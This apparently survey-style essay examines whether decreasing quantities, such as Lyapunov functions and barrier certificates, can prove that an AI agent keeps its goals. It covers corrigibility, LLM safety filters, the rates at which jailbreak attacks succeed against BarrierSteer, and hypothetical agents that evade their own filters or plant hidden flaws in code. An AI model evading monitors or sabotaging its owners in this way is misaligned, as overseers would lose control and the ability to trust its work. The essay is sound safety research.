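# Can a quantity that never increases certify that an AI agent keeps its goals?

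## What a decreasing quantity can prove

A Lyapunov function assigns a number to each state of a changing system. The number is lowest at the state the system's designers want, and it never increases as the system runs. With such a function, one can prove that the system will stay near its target forever without calculating its path. The Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov set out the method in his 1892 doctoral thesis. Few people used it until the Cold War, when engineers found that it could determine whether aerospace guidance systems were stable in cases that other methods could not handle.

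AI safety researchers would like a proof of this kind about the goals of an AI agent, a system that acts on its own to get something done. Suppose a company deploys an agent with a goal that its owners approve. The agent then learns for years, taking in new data, rewriting its own instructions, and perhaps helping to build the model that replaces it. Nobody can predict what it will learn, but the owners would still like a proof, on the day they switch it on, that its goal will not change. A certificate is a function together with a proof that it meets the conditions from which a guarantee follows. It is attractive here because it doesn't require predicting what the agent will learn.

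### States, update rules and Lyapunov functions

A dynamical system consists of a state and an update rule. The state is everything about the system at one moment that affects what happens next. The update rule is a function f that turns the present state x into the next one, x′ = f(x). This definition also covers systems with memory. Mei and Bullo (2017) prove in *LaSalle Invariance Principle for Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* that a rule that depends on the last m steps becomes a one-step rule once the state includes the values from those steps. An agent's stored notes and past conversations therefore count as part of its state.

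Take the rule x′ = 0.8x, with 0 as the target, and let V(x) = x². From x = 1, the state runs 1, 0.8, 0.64, and V runs 1, 0.64, 0.41, falling to about 0.01 after ten steps. Each step multiplies V by 0.64 wherever the system starts, so V never rises.

*Lyapunov Theory for Discrete Time Systems* (Bof, Carli and Schenato, 2018) gives the general conditions. V must be continuous, zero at the target and positive everywhere else in the region under study, and V(f(x)) must never exceed V(x). These conditions involve only single states and single steps, so one can check them without running the system. If they hold, then for any chosen distance, a system that starts close enough to the target will always stay within that distance of it.

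The method saves no work in the toy example, since x after t steps is just 0.8 to the power t. *Categorical Lyapunov Theory I* (Ames, Moeller and Tabuada, 2025) remarks that nobody would need Lyapunov functions if every system could be solved this way. The method is more useful for a pendulum with friction. There is no practical formula for the pendulum's angle over time, but *Underactuated Robotics* (Tedrake, 2024), course notes from MIT, gives its total energy in one line. The energy changes at the rate −bω², where b is the strength of the friction and ω is the speed of rotation. That rate is never positive, so the energy never rises.

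Conversely, every system with a stable resting point has a Lyapunov function, so if an agent's goal is stable and can be modelled as such a point, a suitable V exists. Bof and colleagues prove a version of this converse for systems that approach their target exponentially fast. They build V by adding up the squared distances from the target over the next N steps, so computing it requires already knowing the trajectory. It is hard to find a V that somebody can write down and check, and Tedrake counts this difficulty among the main limitations of the method for any system of interest.

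### Staying close, arriving and stopping

If a quantity V never rises, a system that starts with V at or below some value c stays in the set of states where V ≤ c. This set is called a level set, and it is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside it never leaves. In the toy example, the level set for c = 1 is the interval from −1 to 1. To keep the system within a chosen distance of the target, one picks c small enough that the level set fits within that distance, and starts the system inside the set. The same reasoning underlies barrier certificates, which show that a system stays out of a forbidden region.

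The guarantee may hold only near the target. Tedrake works through a system whose state x changes at the rate −x + x³. The quantity V = x²/2 then changes at the rate −x² + x⁴, which is negative for any x between −1 and 1 other than 0, and positive for x below −1 or above 1. The system therefore returns to 0 if it starts at 0.9, but x grows without bound if it starts at 1.1. A certificate of this sort for an agent would cover small departures from the intended goal, but not the case where the agent's goal was already too far from the intended one when it began work.

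A level set of V can consist of separate pieces. If a system moves in steps, as a model does when its developers retrain it, one large step can carry the state from one piece to another without V rising. A measure of drift that was low at two quite different goals would therefore not rule out a switch between them.

A quantity that never increases can keep a system near its target without making it settle there. The energy of a frictionless pendulum, for example, stays constant, and the pendulum swings for ever. Bof and colleagues prove that if V falls strictly at every state other than the target, a system that starts near enough converges to the target. A pendulum with friction does not quite meet this condition, because at the top of each swing it is momentarily still and loses no energy.

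LaSalle's principle deals with such pauses when the state remains in a closed and bounded region where V never rises. Every trajectory in the region approaches the largest invariant set among the states where V does not fall, meaning the part of those states in which the system could remain forever. A pendulum cannot remain at the top of its swing, because gravity immediately pulls it down again, so it must approach a point of rest. The principle does not determine which point of rest, and perfect upright balance is one of them.

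Tedrake describes a controller that swings up a pole mounted on a moving cart, where V measures how far the pole's energy is from the energy it would have standing upright. V never rises, but a whole loop of states has that energy, and the pole approaches the loop, so the engineer has to switch to a second controller to balance it. Likewise, if a measure of goal drift is zero for a family of goals, driving it to zero does not determine which of them the agent ends up with.

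To prove that a process ends, one needs a quantity that strictly decreases in a well-founded order, which is an order with no infinite descending chain. The whole numbers from 0 upwards are well founded, so a count that starts at 50 can drop at most 50 times. The non-negative real numbers are not well founded. The sequence 1, 0.64, 0.41 falls forever without reaching 0, so a process can converge without ever stopping. Computer scientists use well-founded orders to prove that programs halt, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing in 1949. *Ranking Functions for Linear-Constraint Loops* defines a ranking function as a map from a program's states into a well-founded order such that the value drops at every step.

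The decreasing quantity can also be a pair of whole numbers, compared by the first entry and, in a tie, by the second. A process that lowers this pair at every step may go from (3, 0) to (2, 1,000,000), but it must still end. Ordinals extend such orders much further. If every change an agent made to itself lowered the value of a ranking function, the agent could change itself only finitely many times, but its goal after the last change might still be bad.

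In the strict sense, an invariant is a quantity that stays constant, like the energy of the frictionless pendulum. An invariant therefore never increases, but some invariants are worthless. The function that equals 7 at every state proves nothing, because each of its level sets contains either every state or none. It fails the requirement that V be lowest at the target and higher elsewhere. A worthless invariant is easier to choose by mistake for goals than for a pendulum. If a developer scores each version of an agent by how well its actions serve whatever goal that version has, the score can stay perfect however much the goal changes.

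### Errors that stay bounded and errors that add up

Real learning does not follow x′ = 0.8x exactly, because data are noisy, training objectives are approximate, and any update may shift an agent's goal a little. Whether these shifts matter over years depends on whether something pulls the goal back.

Suppose an error e starts at zero and each step adds 0.01. If each step also removes a tenth of the existing error, the rule is e′ = 0.9e + 0.01. After ten steps e is about 0.065. It approaches 0.1 but never exceeds it, because at 0.1 each step would remove as much error as it adds. If nothing removes old error, the rule is e′ = e + 0.01, and the error reaches 1 after 100 steps and 10 after 1,000.

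A rule is a contraction if each step multiplies distances by at most a fixed factor k below 1. If each step also adds an error of at most d, the accumulated error cannot exceed d/(1 − k). This limit rises steeply as k approaches 1. For d = 0.01, it is 1 at k = 0.99 and 10 at k = 0.999.

In the contracting example, e rises from 0 to nearly 0.1, so it is not strictly a Lyapunov function there, but the interval from 0 to 0.1 is still a forward invariant set. Tedrake treats a similar case, in which x changes at the rate −x + x³ + α and α is an unknown push between −1/4 and 1/4. The push moves the resting point, but the states with x²/2 ≤ 1/3 form a forward invariant set for every push in that range. The much smaller set with x²/2 < 1/32 is not forward invariant, because the push can carry the state out of it. A realistic certificate for goals would probably guarantee that the agent stays within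 a band around the intended goal, with the width of the band depending on the size of the errors.

Results about learning often limit only the size of each step. *MMLA* (2026), a paper on agents that learn through a memory, contains a theorem of this type about an agent's policy, the probabilities with which it picks each action in a given situation. The theorem assumes that each update changes the policy by at most κ in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The total variation distance between the first and last policies, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of actions, is then at most the sum of √(κ/2) over all updates. With κ = 0.0002, each update adds 0.01 to the bound. After 100 updates the bound reaches 1, the largest possible distance between two distributions, so it no longer rules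 anything out.

That is a worst case, since steps may cancel. But even independent random steps of 0.01 in either direction typically move a quantity about 0.1 from its start after 100 steps, and about 1 after 10,000. Unless something pulls the quantity back, small steps delay a large drift but don't prevent it. For random processes, the counterpart of a Lyapunov function is a supermartingale, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value.

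One response is to monitor total drift as well as the drift at each step. *SAHOO* (2026), a framework for systems that improve themselves in repeated cycles, requires a Goal Drift Index to stay below a threshold learned from data. Developers can treat a crossing as an alarm, but the requirement doesn't prove that the index will stay below the threshold.

*MMLA* also gives a short proof that any update that changes the policy makes it worse by some standard. The update must make some action less likely, so the policy does worse if policies are scored by how often they take that action. Limiting the size of updates therefore can't make them safe in general, and a claim that an update is safe has to specify what the agent is for.

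### What it would mean for a goal to stay put

For an agent that serves people, the standard has to come from people. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) offers definitions that closely fit the Lyapunov picture. The principal is the person or institution entitled to set the agent's goal, and the goal they set is the reference goal. The operative goal, the one the agent acts on, is whatever the agent's internal representation of its goal refers to in its environment. Value drift is movement of the operative goal away from the reference goal, measured as a distance that is zero when the two agree and positive when they do not. The paper defines goal preservation as zero drift at every future step. For an agent that can reproduce or rebuild itself, this requirement has to extend to its successors, the agents it builds or turns into.

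On Li and colleagues' definition, an authorised revision creates a new reference goal, and drift is measured against that goal from then on. Suppose an agent sits at the target 0, V is its squared distance from the target, and the principal moves the target to 1. V jumps from 0 to 1 although the agent has not moved. If the update rule then pulls the agent towards 1 at the same rate as before, V falls to 0.64 and then 0.41. A certificate for an agent that people may redirect must therefore let V rise when they revise the goal, and at no other time.

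Testers then have to distinguish proper changes from drift. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), a review of test methods, concludes that they lack a general criterion for goal drift or goal maintenance. For example, an agent that reorders its priorities in response to fresh intelligence is adapting as it should, while one that optimises for a misreading of its commander's intent has drifted. The review treats this distinction as an open problem and lists several proposed measures, all of which are at an early stage and none of which is standard.

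*Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) uses the word "corrigible" for an AI system that accepts redirection, meaning that it cooperates when its makers intervene to make what they see as a correction. The paper studies an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, which is the first of the five requirements as Nayebi (2026) restates them. It should have no incentive to prevent or cause the press, and it should pass the same behaviour on to any subsystem it creates and any later version of itself. None of the proposals that Soares et al. examined met every requirement. *Corrigibility Transformation* treats corrigibility as a property of the goal itself, where a corrigible goal allows changes that people request through designated channels.

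Corrigibility and goal preservation can conflict, because an agent determined to keep its present goal has a reason to resist the people who want to change it, even when they are entitled to do so.

According to the AI Alignment Forum's entry on *reflective stability*, an agent is reflectively stable in some respect if, given the choice of how to build a successor or rewrite its own code, it will only build a successor that thinks similarly in that respect. An agent that cares only about the number of paperclips is reflectively stable in that respect, because it will try to build only agents with the same goal. A satisficer, which accepts any plan whose expected result is good enough, is not reflectively stable, because it would approve of another satisficer but may also approve of a maximiser that it expects to do well enough.

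This definition has no reference goal, so the paperclip agent is reflectively stable even if its owners wanted something else. In Lyapunov's terms, its goal is a resting point that may be far from the target.

### What a certificate for goals would need

A certificate for an agent's goals would need a state, an update rule, a reference goal, and a function of the state that somebody can evaluate.

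The state has to include everything through which the goal could change. For a language model agent, that means the numerical weights of its network, its memory and its instructions. If the agent can influence its own future training data, part of its surroundings belongs in the state as well. A Lyapunov argument can handle a very large state because it never follows the state in detail. But leaving something out can invalidate the argument, because the goal may then change through a part that V does not measure.

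A proof does not require exact knowledge of the update rule. Tedrake shows that a single V can serve for a whole range of rules, provided that it decreases under each of them. For the rate −x + αx³, the guaranteed region is |x| < 1 when α is exactly 1, and it shrinks to |x| < 0.82 when α may lie anywhere between 3/4 and 3/2. But the range of possible rules must be stated beforehand, and for an agent it must include whatever the agent may come to learn and whatever it may do to itself. Stating that range is far more demanding than stating an interval for one coefficient.

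The reference goal must be in a form that lets us define a distance between it and the goal the agent acts on. People usually state goals in words, while a network's goal, if it has one, is somewhere in its weights. A person or a program must also be able to compute the function from the available information. The function must be low only where the agent's goal is the intended one, and it must not depend on the agent's own account of what it wants.

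Where someone supplies all four, the theorem can be very strong. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) takes up the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should care for people as a mother cares for her child. It uses a declared world with finitely many states, in which every action has a harm grade of 0, 4/5 or 1. The procedure starts with a harm limit b and a list of all the states. It removes any state that has no action with harm at most b whose possible outcomes all remain on the list, and repeats this until no more states can be removed. The number of states left falls with each removal, so it is a ranking function and the procedure must end. Some controller can keep harm at or below b forever from the states that remain, but no controller can do so from any other state.

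Let D(s) be the lowest limit on harm that a controller can guarantee from state s. If a gate blocks every action that would give up this guarantee, D never rises and harm never exceeds D's starting value, whatever the agent learns or whatever reward it pursues. The gate may itself be a learned estimate, as long as its error stays below 1/10, which is half the smallest gap between harm grades. Within that margin, a worse action cannot score above a better one.

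The proof applies only if the declared list of states and outcomes is complete, the harm grades are right, and the gate keeps screening every action. If D is 1 at the start, the theorem still holds but excludes no action, since no action has a harm grade above 1. The quantity that never rises is a level of harm, and the theorem allows any policy and any reward, so the agent's goal may drift without limit even while the gate screens its actions.

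## Barrier certificates and forbidden regions

A barrier certificate proves that a system never enters a set of forbidden states. The system doesn't have to settle anywhere or have a target. Stephen Prajna and Ali Jadbabaie introduced the method in 2004, and engineers have since used it on robots, drones and quantum systems. For an AI agent, the forbidden states might be those where it has written something harmful or where its owners can no longer shut it down.

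### The conditions and the proof

The certificate is a function B of the state. In the form given by Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, for systems that change continuously, B must be differentiable and meet three conditions:

- B is zero or negative at every state where the system may start.
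- B is positive at every forbidden state.
- Wherever B is exactly zero, the system's motion makes B fall.

Suppose such a system got from a starting state to a forbidden one. B would then go from zero or below to above zero. Since B changes continuously, there would be a last moment at which it was zero, after which it would stay positive until the system reached the forbidden state. But by the third condition B is falling at that moment, so it would be negative immediately afterwards. This is a contradiction, so the system never reaches a forbidden state.

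The third condition applies only to states where B is zero. B may rise anywhere else in the safe region, whereas a Lyapunov function may not rise at all. A system with a barrier certificate can therefore keep moving around inside the safe region forever.

A system that moves in steps could jump over the boundary without landing on it, so for such a system the third condition has to cover the whole safe side: if B is at or below zero now, it must be at or below zero after the next step. Since B starts at or below zero, it then stays there after every step.

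Suppose a system's state x changes at each step by the rule x′ = 0.9x + d, where d is an outside push that may differ from step to step. The system starts at x = 0, and every x above 1 is forbidden. The function B(x) = x − 1 is negative at the start and positive in the forbidden region. If x is at most 1 and d is at most 0.1, the next x is at most 0.9 + 0.1 = 1, so B stays at or below zero. This proves that the system never enters the forbidden region, however long it runs, if every push is at most 0.1.

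With d = 0.15 the proof fails, because x = 1 leads to 1.05. A system can still be safe when a proof fails, since a different B might work. No B can work here, because a steady push of 0.15 takes x to 0.977 after ten steps and 1.029 after eleven.

The certificate needs a limit on every push. Knowing that the pushes average 0.1 would not be enough, because one push of 0.15 takes x from 0.95 to 1.005. For an agent's goal, the limit would have to cover the effect of every future batch of training data.

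### Changing an action only as far as necessary

Often a controller controls part of how the system's state changes, and engineers can then make the system safe by restricting which actions the controller may choose. They use a control barrier function h that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside, which by convention is the opposite sign to B. At every safe state, at least one available action must keep h from falling too fast.

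*Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, explains that a safety filter replaces a controller's proposed action with the closest action that satisfies the condition. If the proposed action already satisfies it, the filter changes nothing. For systems that move in steps, *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025) uses the condition h(x′) ≥ γh(x), where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If h starts at or above zero, it can shrink towards zero but never go below it.

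Suppose an agent in the example chooses d and always asks for 0.15. Let h(x) = 1 − x and γ = 0.5. At x = 0.5, h is 0.5 and must stay at or above 0.25, so the filter allows any push up to 0.3 and leaves the request unchanged. At x = 0.9, the largest allowed push is 0.14, so the filter reduces the request to that. At x = 1, it allows only 0.1. The state approaches 1 without exceeding it. A larger γ makes the filter intervene earlier.

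The filter can work only if a safe action exists. If the smallest push available at x = 1 were 0.12, no filter could keep the system safe. The filter must also correctly predict what each action will do.

### Training a network as a barrier and checking it

In the toy example, it is easy to see that x − 1 works. For a system with several interacting variables, researchers often train a neural network to serve as B. Training doesn't prove that the network meets the conditions everywhere, because it tests them only at a finite number of sampled states, and the network may violate them at states it wasn't tested on.

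*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes the usual remedy, a loop with two programs. A learner trains the network on sampled states. A verifier then searches the whole state space for a state that violates the conditions. If it finds one, that counterexample goes into the training data and the learner trains the network again. The loop ends when the verifier proves that no counterexample exists, or when time runs out.

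Many of these networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network is linear within each of many small regions. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025) prove in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that the system can never leave the safe set if and only if its motion does not point outwards in any region along the boundary. Their program finds one boundary region by repeatedly halving a line between a safe point and an unsafe one. It then moves through neighbouring regions until it has covered the whole boundary, and checks each region.

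Because the condition is exact, the program can prove that a network is not a valid barrier, where an earlier method could only return "unknown". Ren and colleagues tested 24 trained networks on four systems with two to six dimensions. They verified 17 and proved that the other 7 were not valid barriers. Checking time rose steeply with size. On the six-dimensional system, a network with two layers of 12 neurons took about 90 times as long to check as one with two layers of 8. It also took about 8,000 times as long as the quickest check, which was for a single layer of 32 neurons in two dimensions.

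Kranzlmüller and colleagues remove the separate verification step. During training, they pass whole sets of states through the network, enclose all possible outputs in shapes, and penalise the worst value in each shape. If the penalty reaches zero, the conditions hold at every state and the network is a proven barrier. On 13 test systems with two to nine dimensions, this worked from all ten random starting points, with average times between 0.5 and 19 seconds. On an eight-dimensional system, it took 1.0 second. FOSSIL, a tool that uses the loop, took 47.7 seconds on the same system and succeeded in only 80% of runs. The slowest system had two dimensions but a more complicated law of motion. The networks were tiny, typically with about ten neurons.

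A barrier can come from an untrusted source, as long as the check is sound. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, fine-tuned a language model to write barrier formulas for a given system. They made training examples by picking a formula first and then constructing a system for which it was a valid barrier. A conventional solver checks each formula the model proposes, so a mistake by the model wastes time but cannot produce a false certificate. They report that their method is several orders of magnitude faster than traditional numerical search.

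All these systems are very small compared with a language model. Henzinger and colleagues use a grid to explain why larger systems are harder to check. A check that needs ten points along each dimension needs a million points in six dimensions. The language model Llama 2 7B represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a list of 4,096 numbers at every layer. Some methods are more efficient than a grid, but nobody has carried out an exhaustive check of this kind at anything near that size.

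Checking the barrier at run time avoids much of this work, since a system visits only a tiny part of its state space. Henzinger and colleagues built a monitor that computes, at every step, which states the system could soon reach, and verifies the barrier only there. They tested it on one satellite approaching another, a system with six dimensions. For a barrier network with eight layers of 16 neurons, an ordinary check of the full space had not finished after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, and the controller acts every 100 milliseconds. The monitor found violations of the barrier conditions in 5 of 323 runs when it checked 40 steps ahead, and in 164 when it checked 200 steps, or 20 seconds, ahead.

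The monitor warns before the satellite reaches the region where the barrier is invalid. It cannot assure at launch that the whole mission will be safe, and a warning helps only if a backup controller can still act in time. Henzinger and colleagues note that a system already close to the edge of the safe set may leave it before the backup can respond.

### Barriers for language models

A language model adds one token at a time to a text, predicting each token from the text so far. Miyaoka and Inoue treat that text as the state and the next token as the action. Their example of a safe set is text with a positive tone. To compute h, they use a second model that classifies sentiment, and subtract the larger of its "negative" and "neutral" scores from its "positive" score.

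Before the model outputs each token, the filter tests each candidate. If h is now 0.6 and γ is 0.5, it discards every token that would bring h below 0.3 and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. Miyaoka and Inoue prove that this is the smallest change to the model's probabilities, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that satisfies the condition. The filter doesn't change the model's weights. They built the system with Llama 3. In *CBF-LLM* (2024), an earlier version of the work, they reported that the filter reduced the number of interventions needed. In *Topic Maintenance in Large Language Models Using Control Barrier Functions*, Senoo, Inoue and Miyaoka used the same filter to keep a chatbot on topic.

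The proof holds for h as the classifier computes it. But the classifier was trained on complete texts, and the filter applies it to unfinished ones. Miyaoka and Inoue point out that the classifier may be accurate on "It is a nice day." but inaccurate on "It is a".

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) presents BarrierSteer, a method that works inside the network. Its state is the hidden state, the list of numbers at an intermediate layer, the twentieth, after the model has processed the user's request and the reply so far. Nobody knows in advance which hidden states are safe, so Tran and colleagues learned the safe set from examples.

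The training data came from 320 harmful behaviours in HarmBench, a benchmark of dangerous requests, with another 80 kept for testing. Nine attack methods turned these behaviours into prompts meant to make a model comply, including prompts written by people and strings of characters found by automatic search. Each reply was labelled safe or unsafe, and every token's hidden state took its reply's label, so even a harmless opening phrase in a harmful reply counted as unsafe. A five-layer network then learned to give safe hidden states a value of zero or more and unsafe ones a negative value.

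While the model generates text, BarrierSteer computes this value for each new hidden state. If the value is negative, the method replaces the model's step with the nearest one that satisfies the control barrier condition. A formula gives the replacement step directly, so a correction takes 2.4 milliseconds per token on the smallest model, compared with 140 to 191 milliseconds for the closest rival method.

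Tran and colleagues tested four models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They also used a tenth attack, which was kept out of the training data and adapts its prompts to the defended model. The table gives percentages first without BarrierSteer, then with it. The last two columns show the share of harmless prompts the model refused and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

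| Model | Success of nine attacks | Success of adaptive attack | Harmless prompts refused | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70.0 → 53.0 | 28.0 → 32.0 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74.0 → 19.6 | 20.4 → 21.0 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72.0 → 1.6 | 41.6 → 43.4 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62.0 → 24.8 | 27.6 → 29.4 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

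The nine attacks almost stopped working. The adaptive attack still succeeded in about half of its attempts on Gemma, though results varied widely between runs. Tran and colleagues write that the method preserves the models' usefulness, and the results for three of the four models support this. Qwen2 lost about half its accuracy in mathematics, even at the weakest steering strength they tried. Two rival steering methods reduced its accuracy just as much.

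Stronger steering blocks more attacks but makes the model less useful. On Qwen2, raising the strength from 0.01 to 0.3 cut the adaptive attack's success rate from 24.8% to 1.3%, but the share of harmless prompts the model refused rose from 29% to 70%. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 56% to 44%. The models tested were also small ones from 2023 and 2024, and Tran and colleagues leave larger and more capable models to future work.

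Separately trained barriers can work together. Tran and colleagues trained a barrier for each of 14 categories of harm and merged them into a single smooth function that is positive only where all 14 barriers are positive. On Qwen2, the share of harmful replies was 22.8% with no barrier, 4.7% on average with a single barrier, and 0.9% with all 14 combined.

### One step, one reply or a whole conversation

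BarrierSteer's theorem covers a single step. It assumes that, near the current hidden state, steering can move the state in any direction needed. Under that assumption, a state inside the learned safe set stays there, and a state outside moves back towards it. In an actual model, the next hidden state also depends on which token the model picks. Tran and colleagues accept this and recompute the correction at every token, without assuming that their approximation describes a whole reply.

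The return to the safe set can also be slow. At the strength used for the table, the condition requires a violation to shrink by only about 1% per token, so the theorem allows it to take about 69 tokens to halve. The near-zero success of the nine attacks is therefore an experimental finding, and it is better than the theorem would suggest.

In *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result for a more idealised model. They treat the network's layers as moments in time. A trajectory is one pass of the tokens through the layers, and they steer it by altering the first token. Their penalty function grows without limit as the toxicity score nears a chosen safety margin. If the score starts outside that margin and certain technical conditions hold, it stays outside, even under small disturbances. The model leaves out the separate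 layers of a real network and the random choice of tokens.

Miyaoka and Inoue's condition holds for every token that the model adds, however long the text, but not for the user's messages. Each new message changes the state without passing through the filter, like a push d with no known bound, so a user could bring h below zero in one turn.

*Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi Turn Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) addresses this case by treating the whole dialogue as the state and each turn as a step. A neural barrier function predicts whether a user's query would lead towards a harmful reply, given the earlier dialogue, and a filter blocks queries predicted to do so. The guarantee applies at each turn, provided the learned function's predictions are correct for the queries it receives.

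A text may already be on course to become unsafe before any single token looks bad, and looking further ahead helps to catch this. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, train a monitor to forecast unsafe completions several tokens in advance. *RBCBF* treats a violation as the result of risk built up along the text, and repairs it by going back to an earlier token.

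Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, track the total harm in a reply by subtracting each token's harm from a safety budget. Harm is never negative, so the remaining budget never increases. Emptying the budget carries an infinite penalty, so any policy with a chance of emptying it has an infinite expected penalty. A policy with a finite expected penalty therefore stays within budget with probability one. The working version relies on a learned estimate of future penalties and a limited search among possible continuations. It produced safe replies 91% of the time on the Alpaca-7B model and 100% of the time on Beaver-7B-v3.

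In some settings, harm appears only over many exchanges. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes systems for autism therapy at home and for calming pupils in schools. Each reply may be acceptable even as the system drifts into a role it should not have. In the proposed framework, a second model checks each proposed reply against outside rules, taking the whole interaction into account. The paper offers no absolute formal guarantee, because the state of the interaction cannot be determined with certainty and social norms are hard to turn into precise conditions.

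### What connects the boundary to the goal

Each of these methods proves something about a score. People care whether the text does harm, and an agent's owners care what it is trying to achieve. The proof addresses those concerns only if the score reflects harm or the agent's goals.

The mathematics cannot show that a score measures toxicity. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves that, if one controls the first token, any function that meets some mild assumptions becomes a control barrier function. Engineers can therefore use almost any toxicity score they like, but the theorem applies equally well to a score that has nothing to do with toxicity. If a developer trained the classifier on wrong labels, the guarantee would still hold, but it would cover the wrong region.

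Tran and colleagues answer that their guarantee holds only if the learned barriers capture the intended safety property, and that it applies to hidden states and is not a worst-case guarantee about the text. Singh and colleagues likewise write that their guarantees are about their model and its score, "not about the behaviour of a deployed LLM". BarrierSteer's connection between hidden states and harm is therefore empirical. It depends on how well the learned boundary in the hidden states matches the labels on the training replies, and on how well those labels match what people regard as harmful. An automated classifier also decided which test replies were harmful.

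The adaptive attack tests this chain. When the attack succeeds, either the model gave a harmful reply even though its hidden states stayed on the safe side of the learned boundary, or the steering failed to keep them there. The theorem does not rule out the first case, and it rules out the second only if its local approximation holds.

A margin can compensate for some error. Singh and colleagues show that if a smooth substitute for a classifier always scores within 0.05 of the original, and the filter keeps the substitute's score at least 0.2 below the threshold, then the original classifier's score stays at least 0.15 below the threshold. Extending the guarantee to actual harm by the same arithmetic would require a limit on the classifier's error for every possible text, including texts an attacker chose because the classifier misjudges them, and no such limit is known.

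The connection to the model's goal is weaker still, because none of these methods represents that goal. An agent that wanted to sabotage its owner's software could write harmless-looking code with a hidden flaw, and every toxicity score would stay on the safe side of the boundary. An agent with the intended goal might cross the boundary while summarising a murder trial.

Training a barrier on goals instead would require hidden states labelled by whether the agent had the right goal at the time. A person can label a reply as harmful by reading it, but an agent whose goal has drifted may write the same reply as one whose goal has not. Without a way to tell the two agents apart, no one can produce the labels needed to train the barrier.

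### Why avoiding a region is an easier aim

The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) notes that one can formulate alignment as either enforcing safety or tracking a trajectory. Goal preservation resembles tracking, whereas a barrier certificate only has to show that the agent stays out of certain states.

In the toy example, a steady push of 0.1 carries x almost all the way to the forbidden region, and the barrier certificate holds the whole time. If x measured goal drift, the certificate would still hold for any amount of drift short of that region.

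In return, a barrier's designers only have to describe what the agent must never do, which is often easier than describing everything it should aim for. They can also keep the same barrier when the agent's owners change its goal, whereas a Lyapunov function has to be centred on the new target. A barrier therefore suits an agent that is supposed to accept correction.

A filter outside the agent can enforce a barrier without anyone reading or changing the agent's goal. The gate on harmful actions in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* works this way.

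The drawback is that an agent with a bad goal still has reason to get past the filter. In the earlier example, the agent that asks for 0.15 keeps asking at every step. The nine fixed attacks on Gemma almost never got past BarrierSteer, but the attack that adapted to the defence got through about half the time. A capable agent trying to get round its own filter would probably behave more like the adaptive attack.

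Barriers are therefore most promising where people can observe the forbidden region directly and the agent cannot tamper with the measurement. A spending limit is a simple example. B is the amount spent minus the limit, so no classifier has to learn it. The bank can refuse any payment that would make B positive, even if the agent's goal has changed completely.

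## Decreasing functions for learned policies and for learning itself

A bank can enforce a spending limit without knowing how an agent chooses its purchases. Proving anything about the choices themselves requires the rule that produces them, which in most current agents comes from training. The learned policy acting in its environment is one dynamical system, and the training process that changes the policy is another.

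In the first system, the policy is frozen after training. The state is the condition of the world, along with any notes the agent keeps, and the update rule combines the policy with the world's response. A certificate for this system describes how the trained agent will behave. In the second system, the agent is still learning. The state is the agent's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the update rule is the learning algorithm. Goal drift through learning happens in the second system, but researchers have mostly built certificates for the first.

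### A frozen policy and its value function

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to collect reward or, equivalently, to avoid cost. Many of its algorithms also learn a value function J, which estimates the total future cost from each state under the agent's policy. Each step of delay multiplies a cost's weight by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later costs count for less. J is a natural candidate for a Lyapunov function because training has already produced it and it should be low near the target, where little cost remains.

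Discounting can make J rise. By definition, J(x) = c + γJ(x′), where c is the cost of the current step. Suppose J(x) is 20, c is 1 and γ is 0.9. Then J rises to 19/0.9, or about 21.1, at the next state. Without discounting, it would fall to 19. In general, J falls only if the current cost is more than (1 − γ)J(x), and a policy that puts off its costs can violate that condition.

A policy can be optimal for its discounted objective and still be unstable. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) discusses the system x′ = 2x + u, where x is the state, x′ is the next state, u is the control, and each step costs x² + u². The optimal policy is stable exactly when the discount factor γ is above 1/3. With γ = 0.5, it multiplies x by 0.72 at each step. With γ = 0.3, future costs count for so little that it lets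 x grow by 8% per step. However, an earlier test, which adds a correction to the value function and requires the sum to fall at every step, certifies stability only when γ is above 0.809.

Long and colleagues use a generalised Lyapunov function V, which may rise on some steps as long as a weighted average of its next M values is below its present value. The weights must average at least 1. Suppose V is 1 now, 1.2 after one step and 0.6 after two, and the weights are 0.4 and 1.6. The weighted average is (0.4 × 1.2 + 1.6 × 0.6)/2 = 0.72, so the condition holds even though V rises at first. If none of the next M values were below the present one, their weighted average could not be below it either. V must therefore reach a lower value within M steps, then a lower one again, and Long and colleagues prove that the state converges to the target. In their example, looking two steps ahead lowers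 the certified threshold for γ from 0.809 to 0.623, and longer horizons bring it close to 1/3.

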